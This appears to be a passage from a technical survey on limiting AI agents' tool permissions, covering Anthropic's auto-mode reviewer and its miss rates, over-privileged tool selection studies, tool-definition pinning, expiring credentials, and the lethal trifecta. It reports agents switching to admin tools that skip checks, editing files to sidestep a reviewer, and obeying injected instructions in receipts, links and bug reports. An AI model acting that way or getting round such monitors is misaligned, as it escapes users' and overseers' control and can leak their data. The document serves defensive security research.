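Surapani and colleagues recommend applying an old security principle called complete mediation to agents. It means checking every attempted access when it happens, instead of relying on broad access granted at the start. Unlike people, a model can do this hundreds of times a day.

The `auto` setting in Anthropic's Managed Agents checks each tool call before it runs. Anthropic says the check considers factors including the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It then allows the call, denies it or leaves the decision to a person. If the check denies a call as high-risk, the developer's program can't override the denial.

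This lets the service treat two calls to the same tool differently. It could allow "send message" for a reply the user requested and deny it for a copy of the thread addressed to a stranger. Only the user's own messages count as evidence of what the user wants, not web pages or tool servers' responses, so a malicious server can't authorize its own calls. But if a developer passes on messages from untrusted outsiders as if they were the user's, those outsiders can get calls approved.

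Claude Code has a similar reviewer, called auto mode. It normally checks shell commands and calls to outside tools, but it doesn't check file reads and edits inside the project. The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the tools' results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer first makes a quick pass that errs on the side of blocking. If that pass flags a call, the reviewer reasons about the call in a slower second pass before deciding whether to block it.

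When auto mode blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Neither system's published description mentions whether a tool is new or has changed since someone approved it. A "send message" tool that appeared yesterday apparently gets the same review as one the user has relied on for a year. The reviewer judges the call and not the server's code, so it would have approved an ordinary email sent through postmark-mcp, which added the hidden recipient after receiving the call.

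A 12 November correction in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In late October, Anthropic also began making it the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second pass cut this to 0.4%, but the share of harmful actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

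The 17% comes from 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A mail connector would raise the same problem if a user said "deal with this thread", which may or may not be permission to send a reply.

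*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to manage software systems, written to be ambiguous in this way. The user's goal was clear in each request, but the exact target or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of those that exceeded the user's authorization, 81.0% went ahead.

This is partly because the reviewer did not check file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. Agents often edited a file to get the effect of a command that the reviewer would have checked. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

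| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real use by Anthropic employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Ambiguous tasks, all 253 actions | 81.0% | Not stated |
| Ambiguous tasks, 160 checked actions | 70.3% | 31.9% |

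These results are compatible because the reviewer is good at recognizing commands that are dangerous in almost any situation but poor at working out the limits of a vague request. Everyday use probably involves both, so neither 11% nor 81% is a good estimate for it. Ji and colleagues ran their test in April, and Anthropic has since improved the reviewer. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and the changes that followed reduced its miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

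Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, in a test run by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. But even without the reviewer, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness. The programmer Simon Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

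It takes less work to classify each tool once, when it first appears, and then apply the user's rules to the whole category. Yan tried this with a language model that read tools' names, descriptions and input formats. When a rule banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test contained many ambiguous tools but no deceptive descriptions, which a malicious developer would probably write.

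### Do agents choose the least powerful tool that works?

An agent can also limit its own authority by choosing a weaker tool when one is enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and three had broader access or bypassed safeguards. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as an unavailable service, but a second call would succeed.

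In one task, a user asked the agent, a small model called Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. When the enrolment tool returned a temporary error, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that skipped all the usual checks. It could have retried or used either of two other ordinary tools.

Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download. It was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. All eleven models predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better.

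Failures made agents much more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks. In 13 tasks it tried one ordinary tool before switching to a powerful one, and in 35 it tried two. This matters for permission creep because a tool that a developer adds later may go unused until another tool fails. If the server has added an "export mailbox" tool and "search mail" times out, the agent might export the whole mailbox to find one receipt.

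Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests seems to be a different skill from choosing a tool with no more privilege than a legitimate request needs.

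Telling agents to use the least powerful tool helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for switching too early to more powerful ones. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. But the training tasks had the same design as the test tasks, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

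### What happens when agents know how powerful each tool is

An agent may choose badly because it doesn't know which tool is more powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October with the same 544 tasks and eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). They added a label such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. For comparison, they tried an instruction to follow least privilege, the label and instruction together, and an irrelevant label that gave the tool's response time.

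The privilege labels alone had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent was given | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

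The first column makes the privilege labels look more effective than they were. The labels halved over-privileged choices as Yang and colleagues define them, but mostly because agents tried all three ordinary tools once before using a powerful one, when they could still have retried an ordinary tool. Combining the labels with the instruction to retry ordinary tools first helped many more agents finish without a powerful tool.

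Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It made over-privileged choices in only 1.5% of tasks but completed just 19.9% of tasks, or 32.0% with the instruction. When it failed, it had usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but repeated failures give users a reason to grant the agent more access or look for a less cautious one.

The labels don't have to be perfect. In a smaller test on two models, they still reduced over-privileged choices after Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the cost ratings with random numbers. Deliberate errors are more dangerous than random ones, because a malicious developer would give the most powerful tool the lowest cost rating. The researchers therefore recommend taking labels from a trusted source, and a tool's developer may not be one. An agent can also ignore an accurate label, so something outside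 the model still has to enforce the limits.

### How many questions would change reviews add?

Someone could instead review a connector only when it changes. Bharti measured an 11.9% monthly chance of change for registry entries. If a user's ten connectors changed at the same rate, the user would have about 1.2 reviews a month (10 × 0.119), or about 14 a year.

Approving every action takes far more decisions than reviewing changes. If every day were like the one in Yan's study, with 18 actions, a user would face 540 prompts in 30 days. Answering them at the participants' speed would take about 71 minutes, while 1.2 change reviews would take 12 minutes at ten minutes each. Ten minutes is much longer than any participant spent on a prompt. Programmers would save more time, since Anthropic estimates that prompts require them to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day.

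Neither kind of check can replace the other. A change review can reveal that a connector has gained a "send message" tool, which a prompt for each call doesn't show. The prompt is still useful because it shows the particular message, and the review can't reveal whether the user wanted to send it.

The registry figure is only a stand-in for changes to live tools, because registry entries don't contain tool definitions. It also counts each server at most once a month, however often the server changes. Counting only changed descriptions gives 3.3%, or one review every three months for ten connectors.

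Popular connectors may change more often. The official and widely downloaded servers that Ameur and colleagues studied averaged roughly 0.7 updates a month each, so ten of them would have about seven updates a month. Not every update changes a tool, but even seven reviews would be far fewer than 540 prompts.

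## How can an approval be tied to what was approved, and made to expire?

A client can store a fingerprint of each tool definition when someone approves it, and block or flag anything that later differs. This catches new tools and rewritten descriptions, but not changes to a server's code or a more powerful token. Replaying test calls can expose some code changes. Expiring credentials limit the damage from changes that go undetected, but researchers have tested them for agents only in small, artificial settings.

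### Pinning, step by step

For tool definitions, pinning works like this:

1. Fetch the tool list and put each definition in a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces.
2. Compute a hash of each definition. A hash is a short string calculated from the text, and changing even one character gives a different string.
3. When the user approves the tools, store the hashes and the full definitions with the approval.
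4. On each new connection, and whenever the server announces a change, repeat the first two steps and compare the hashes.
5. If a hash differs or a tool is new, compare the full definitions to find out what changed.
6. Allow the change, hold it back, or ask someone.

OpenAI's frozen snapshot of a custom server's tools is a form of pinning.

The standard form has to be produced the same way each time. Bharti compared 781 stored hashes of registry descriptions with freshly computed ones and got 34 false alarms, because the program that stored the hashes had stripped extra spaces and the check had not. It also has to keep everything the model or client relies on, including parameter descriptions and labels such as "read-only".

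Step 5 checks whether the change adds power. A new input format adds none if the old format already accepted every call the new one accepts. Developers usually check the reverse, that the new format still accepts every old call, to make sure an update is backward compatible. An update that adds an optional `webhookUrl` argument passes the developers' check but fails the one in step 5.

A program can't compare descriptions this way, because their effect depends on how the model reads them. The cautious approach is to keep giving the model the old description until someone has read the new one, provided the server still accepts the old calls.

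Here is what pinning does with the five changes to the mail connector, first with hashes alone and then with a record of the token's scopes and the approval settings as well:

| Change | Definition hashes | Scopes and settings recorded too |
|---|---|---|
| Server adds "send message" | Caught | Caught |
| "Search mail" gains a "context" parameter | Caught | Caught |
| "Read thread" starts copying mail elsewhere | Missed | Missed |
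| Token gains `gmail.compose` | Missed | Caught |
| User stops requiring approval for writing tools | Missed | Doesn't extend to tools added later |

A client that requests a token can normally find out which scopes it received and store them with the approval. Recording the permissions of a local server's key is harder, because the client may not know what the key permits.

For the last change, the client could save the user's choice as a list of approved hashes instead of a rule about all tools that can write. The choice would then cover "create draft" but not a "send message" tool added a month later. This doesn't help if the vendor loosens the defaults, because the vendor also writes the client that checks the hashes.

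As with freezing a software version, pinning helps only if the approved definition was safe to begin with.

Someone still has to review the changes. Bharti recommends that companies screening registry descriptions recheck an entry whenever its hash changes and periodically sweep the whole registry to cover new entries. In the last 30 days of the study, about 39 descriptions changed per day among roughly 19,000 entries. A small team could probably review that many, but full tool definitions contain much more text than these one-line descriptions and may change more often.

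### Signed definitions and closed tool lists

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that developers sign tool definitions the way they sign software releases. The signature covers the tool's name, description, input format, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature, so someone who takes over a server but doesn't have the developer's key can't publish a new definition in the developer's name.

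The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved. It prompts the user to approve again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number. The client's policy determines how it handles an older version, which matters because an attacker could bring back an old version with a known flaw. The main drawback for users is more approval prompts, since every new version triggers one, even if it only corrects a typo or removes a feature.

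Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a hash of the service's interface specification, so that a change behind the tool would force a new version. This works for an honest developer, but code can change while its interface stays the same. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool starts uploading financial documents while still labeled version 1.0. Its developer could make this change without altering the signed definition, and the client's checks would all pass.

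A signature also doesn't determine which tools the agent should have. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that decides this separately from whether to trust the server. The system began as a way for Enclawed, an agent from Metere's company, to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers.

Before the agent can use a server, the system checks for a signed document that states how sensitive the server's data may be. The signature must come from a key the operator already trusts for that level of sensitivity. The operator then gives each server a closed list of tools. Google doesn't publish a signed document, so its Gmail server gets only the closed list, which includes `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If a malicious email leads the model to call a tool named `delete_everything`, the system blocks the call before anything leaves the machine, even if Google's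 server offers that tool.

In Metere's tests, the system blocked every attempt to get around the tool list and every forged document. But the list identifies tools by name, so a rewritten `search_threads` would apparently stay on it. Metere acknowledges that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving through its permitted tools, and treats tool definitions that change after admission as a separate problem. In the open-source edition, failed checks produce warnings instead of refusals. Signing keys can expire, but the documents can't yet, and there is no way to withdraw a document.

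### Testing a tool's answers

When a server runs on the user's own machine, the client can hash its program files and libraries as well as its definitions, which would reveal a change to "read thread". The client can't hash a remote server's files and can only observe how the server responds.

ProbeID, the system used to measure how often tools change, also works as a defence. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID makes up to 512 test calls to it and stores the answers. Later it repeats a random, secret selection of these calls and blocks the tool if the answers differ too much. The selection has to be secret because a malicious server could otherwise answer those calls as before and change only its answers to other calls.

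More calls make the test more likely to find a change that affects few inputs. If a change affects a share *p* of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of *m* random calls uses an affected input is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. For a change that affects one input in 20, this is 81% with 32 calls and 96% with 64.

Chen and colleagues recorded calls to 77 tools, then ran servers that returned altered results for ten of them. For eight of the ten, at least some of the recorded calls could reveal the change. Using an exact comparison, ProbeID accepted 15.4% of these altered tools with eight test calls, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64. It never blocked an original or unaffected tool. The other two altered tools passed every time because none of their recorded calls was affected by the change.

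The researchers also gave an agent 16 tasks that used the altered servers. Without ProbeID, the agent received wrong values in 15 of them. With it, the agent received wrong values in nine, all from the two tools that the test calls couldn't expose. The benchmark scored every task as successful with or without the check, so ordinary performance measures wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The lack of false alarms applies only to tools that hadn't changed. In a separate test, one version of the check blocked every legitimate update that altered a tool's answers. A person would have to approve new recordings for each of those updates. A full check can also take minutes on a slow remote server.

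ProbeID can't detect changes that leave a tool's answers intact, such as the altered "read thread" or postmark-mcp's hidden recipient. Test calls to a tool that sends mail would also have to run in an isolated copy of the service, or they would send real messages.

### Permissions that end after use

Code that has turned malicious can use whatever its token allows for as long as the token works. It can steal less with a token that reads one folder for an hour than with a permanent token for the whole mailbox. Even with expiry, a user who renews the token every morning exposes each day's mail.

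Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measured how much authority agents keep after they no longer need it. Their measure adds one unit for each unneeded permission available at each step of a task. Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, two are unneeded at every step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero.

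The researchers applied this to 12 constructed tasks in file storage, communication and cloud services:

| How the agent gets permissions | Average excess | Part left over after last use |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the task's domain, from the start | 117.3 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 |

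Asking for permissions later halves the excess in the second row, but leaves just as much authority in place after it is last used. Only revoking permissions reduces this leftover authority. The Model Context Protocol's step-up flow resembles the third row, because each new token also includes the scopes the client requested before. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes the protocol's advice as starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, which limits the excess at the start of a task but not at the end.

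Yu and colleagues also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task that required it to read, draft, send and archive. After the approved message went out, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had ended. The agent completed the required steps in every run.

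These are best-case results for expiry. The researchers told the system in advance which permission each step needed, so the zeros in the last row follow from the design. None of the 12 tasks involved using the same permission twice, retrying a step or choosing between alternative routes. A real agent that had to reread a thread would need a new permission, and a person or system would have to decide whether to grant it.

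### Limits enforced outside the model

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) makes that decision with written rules. Each rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. A separate program checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A "send message" tool that appeared overnight would therefore stay blocked until a rule allowed it.

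A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in one of Alice's emails. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools for this. Once the agent knows which Slack account to use, the model proposes limiting messages to that account.

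Before an update takes effect, a solver (a program that can settle logical questions exactly) checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they do, someone has to approve the update; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the example, the first update needs approval and the second doesn't. If another email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the model is tricked into proposing a rule that allows this, the solver will flag the addition.

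Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Both tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the improvement came from the rules rather than the approval step. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the first set of rules was never updated, and zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion.

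Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the approval step should add few questions. But the zero depends on an attentive reviewer, and people in other experiments approved around half of the actions that went beyond their task. The solver can detect that the rules have grown but can't determine whether the change is justified. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results could lead to looser ones. Progent also can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls.

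*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the scopes of existing services instead of rules about arguments. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the least powerful set of scopes that covers it, measuring a scope's power by the number of operations it allows. Because scopes overlap, picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately may not give the narrowest set overall. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

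If a plan needs more permissions than the agent already has, MiniScope lets the user allow the extra scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. Session permissions expire when the session ends, while Android's automatic reset affects only apps that have gone unused for months. MiniScope also keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

Calculating the scopes and checking the calls added 1% to 6% to running time. When language models tried to choose the scopes themselves in tests on ten real services, leading commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the narrowest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models found it 20% to 34% of the time. Current commercial models may do better.

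Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check real connectors and found six with more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations but needed only 32. These results date from 2025, and the connectors have changed since.

A simulation of three months of Gmail use replaced people with programs that followed either set habits or a language model's judgement. These simulated users had to answer a permission question for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. One modelled on a security-conscious person faced a quarter as many questions as it would have if every operation had needed separate approval. The results show how often questions appear, but not how well people answer them.

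MiniScope prompts users less often because one answer covers a whole scope, which gives it the same weakness as Android's permission groups. A user who permanently allows `gmail.compose` for drafts wouldn't see another prompt if the server later added a "send message" tool. MiniScope also relies on each tool doing what its specification describes, so it doesn't protect against a "read thread" tool that secretly copies mail.

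### Elastic least privilege

A permission that lasts a whole session can remain available long after the agent has finished with it. Parkinson and colleagues propose charging the agent for every minute it holds extra authority, an idea they call elastic least privilege. They haven't built or evaluated the system, and the numbers in their worked example come from a short simulation with settings they picked for illustration.

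Each agent has three limits. Its baseline is the small set of permissions it always holds. Its envelope is the most it can acquire unless its owner changes the policy. Its ceiling rules out certain powers and combinations of powers, however much budget the agent has.

The agent gets any permission between the baseline and the envelope on a lease, which lasts at most 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, so their leases last at most 60 minutes, 20 minutes, and 6 minutes 40 seconds. A permission ends when its lease runs out, the agent gives it back, or the agent's budget reaches zero. A separate program that issues the credentials enforces these rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether the model follows them.

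The penalty per minute for holding extra permissions is their total weight multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, private data, and a way to change things or send them out. If a session has one of the three, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5; if it has two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

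Suppose a coding agent's baseline lets it read the public bug reports of one project. Anyone can write those reports, so the session already includes untrusted input. The user then asks the agent to fix a failing build.

| Extra permissions | Total weight | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read and change the code | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Also administer the project | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 3 | 39 |

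An agent that can change public code can use it to send data out, which doubles the multiplier for every permission it holds, including permission to read. The last row is hypothetical because the ceiling in the paper's example doesn't allow the agent to administer the project.

An agent that asks for both permissions at once and keeps them for 20 minutes accumulates 12 × 20 = 240 units. If it spends six minutes reading to find the fault and then holds both permissions for six minutes to fix it, the total is 1.5 × 6 + 12 × 6 = 81 units.

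The paper's total for the second plan is 93, because repeated requests are weighted more heavily. A request made six minutes after another gets about 1.22 times its usual weight, and this multiplier is smaller for requests spaced further apart. This raises the rate in the second half from 12 to about 14 units per minute. The plan with the lower total is also safer, since the agent can change the code for only six minutes instead of 20.

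In the paper's example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills by five a minute, so the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in any hour unless the owner adds more. That is enough for at most five write permissions held for the whole hour, and fewer at a higher multiplier. This limit applies even if the model ignores how many units each permission uses.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a malicious bug report tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. Each minute, the agent asks to read another private project. The rising cost stops it after eight, and the owner gets one question about 22 projects instead of 22 separate questions. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. By then it could have read everything in them, and the ceiling, not the budget, prevented it from publishing the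 code. The budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent can leak data within seconds of getting access.

The guarantees also require every credential to pass through the program that issues leases. A local tool server with its own key in the machine's settings would be outside the system, and the agent could use all the access that key grants without a lease. Pinning would still be necessary, because the proposal doesn't check whether a tool's definition has changed.

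Whether agents would respond to the prices is also uncertain. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment with privilege labels, most models that saw the labels delayed using the powerful tools more than they avoided them. A hijacked agent could also use the prices to identify sensitive resources. Showing only "low", "medium" or "high" might help. In a test of two small models on 100 tasks, such labels reduced over-privileged choices at least as much as exact numbers did, but the sample was too small to show that they work better.

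For the mail connector, the ceiling would matter more than any price. An inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, so an agent that had read it could not get permission to send in the same session unless the owner made an exception.

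## Why can safe permissions become unsafe together?

A tool that is harmless by itself can be dangerous when combined with the tools an agent already has. If an agent can read private mail, receive messages from strangers and send information out, a stranger's message may trick the agent into leaking the mail. Phones have a related problem, because one app can share its access with another. Agents are harder to check for dangerous combinations because they decide which tools to use together as they work.

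### A mail tool and a website tool

Suppose the mail connector still has only "search mail" and "read thread", and the user adds another company's connector that posts to the user's website. Both decisions are sensible, because the mail connector can't send anything and the website connector can't read anything private. But the agent can now read a thread and publish it. Comparing each connector's old and new tool definitions doesn't reveal the problem, because neither connector has changed.

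Safe permissions can combine to cause harm even without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, looks up industry figures online, summarizes both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but the salaries were for internal use only. The paper calls this "permission laundering". It also cites ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that found 365 vulnerabilities, each involving several tools, in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

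Separating tools that read from tools that write doesn't solve this. A tool that fetches web pages counts as read-only, but the address it requests can carry private text to whoever runs the site.

Anthropic limits Claude's page-fetching tool for this reason. The tool could open addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links inside pages it had fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had used links inside fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

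### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The danger exists because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and can't reliably separate the user's instructions from any in the email. Anyone who can email the user can therefore try to give the agent orders, an attack that Willison named prompt injection.

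An inbox already provides the first two capabilities, so any tool that can send information out completes the trifecta. Someone who reviews the "send message" permission alone will consider whether the agent should send mail, but much of the risk depends on what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues likewise describe the trifecta as a property of an agent's combined capabilities, not of a single call.

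The capabilities can also come from separate systems. Errico and colleagues describe an agent that picks up malicious instructions from a customer support system, collects data from a company database, and sends it out by email. The attacker may have no direct access to the database but can reach it through the agent. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found all three capabilities in nearly every category of tool server.

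Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed most of the attacks reported against their own products, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. But when users combine tools from different sources, no single vendor controls what those tools can do together. Willison argues that these users can stay safe only by avoiding the unsafe combination of permissions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

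Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea by limiting an agent to at most two of three abilities in one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The three abilities are processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

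The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers*, since a hijacked agent can do serious damage without stealing anything.

Meta's own example is an email agent, which can follow the rule in three ways:

| Property the agent gives up | How the email agent would work |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders |
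| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment without real mail |
| Free communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

Each design has a drawback. A trusted sender may forward a malicious message, and an agent without access to real mail can't manage an inbox. Checking drafts depends on the same human attention that failed in most of the approval tests, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

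Limiting who an agent can email can also fail to prevent data leaks. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a seemingly safe permission that let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

### Is the rule too strict?

The most useful agents often need all three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will fit the rule badly, such as a background process that can't keep stopping for human approval. Taken literally, the rule would require supervision for "create draft", because saving a draft changes the mailbox.

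OpenAI offers a similar restriction as an option in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode wasn't meant for everyone because it reduces what the product can do, but that the trade-off was worthwhile for people at higher risk.

The rule is also based on the assumption that models can't resist prompt injection, but they have become better at it. After Claude Code got a perfect score in the test of planted instructions, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". But the test used only 72 scenarios, and Willison doubts that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in ordinary-looking setup instructions for a software package.

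Even a low success rate can be too high, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had the 0.09% chance of success measured without auto mode's reviewer, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9991^1000).

Attackers can also adapt. Willison discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In the results originally reported for most of these defences, almost no attacks had succeeded. The defences predate current models, but the result is a good reason not to rely on tests with a fixed set of attacks.

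### Is it too coarse?

Willison also objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private-data property also covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but someone still has to decide which systems matter.

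The rule also doesn't distinguish one use of private data from another. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software. Refusing access to the key would prevent the task, but granting it doesn't limit the agent to that use. The owner wants to control where the key goes.

ChainCaps, the system by Jiang and colleagues, controls this by giving each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines several inputs, the output gets only the destinations that all the inputs and the tool's own limit allow:

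B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input *n*)

Suppose the agent may show email to the user or save it in a draft, and may show, save, or post content from a public web page to the website. If the agent summarizes an email thread and a web page together, and the summary may be used only in ways allowed for both sources, the agent can show or save it but not post it. The agent's platform is well placed to enforce this rule because the agent's tool calls and their results pass through it. Android, by contrast, generally can't track what an app does with contacts after reading them.

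Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and 0% to 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. On harder ordinary tasks, the false-alarm rate was 45%, or 20% when, between tasks, ChainCaps cleared its record of what the agent had read.

Someone also has to describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. In one test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when given expert descriptions, but only 27.3% when given naive ones. Every new or altered tool therefore adds work. A server like postmark-mcp, which hid a recipient from the agent, would still get around the check.

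Restrictions also accumulate. ChainCaps can't trace which parts of the model's context influenced an output, so it treats all of them as influences. After the agent reads one private thread, the thread's limits apply to everything the agent writes until the record is cleared. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this effect, known as label creep, in teams of agents. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to particular agents each reduced the share of calls that a strict policy might block, but neither removed the problem. The simulation used no language models and counted calls at risk of being blocked, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

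### When one phone app lends its access to another

Android apps can ask each other to do things, which can bypass a user's decision about what each app may do. Suppose one app has permission to send texts and another doesn't. If the first app accepts requests from other apps to send a text notification, the second can send texts through it. Android allows this because the app that sends the text has permission. Felt, Wang and colleagues named this problem in their 2011 paper *Permission Re-Delegation*.

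Researchers examined 872 apps and found that 320 (37%) had sensitive permissions and also left a background component open to other apps. These apps were at risk but not necessarily vulnerable. They then looked for working attacks on Android's 16 preinstalled apps and found 15 vulnerabilities in five of them. For example, any app could get the phone's Settings app to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

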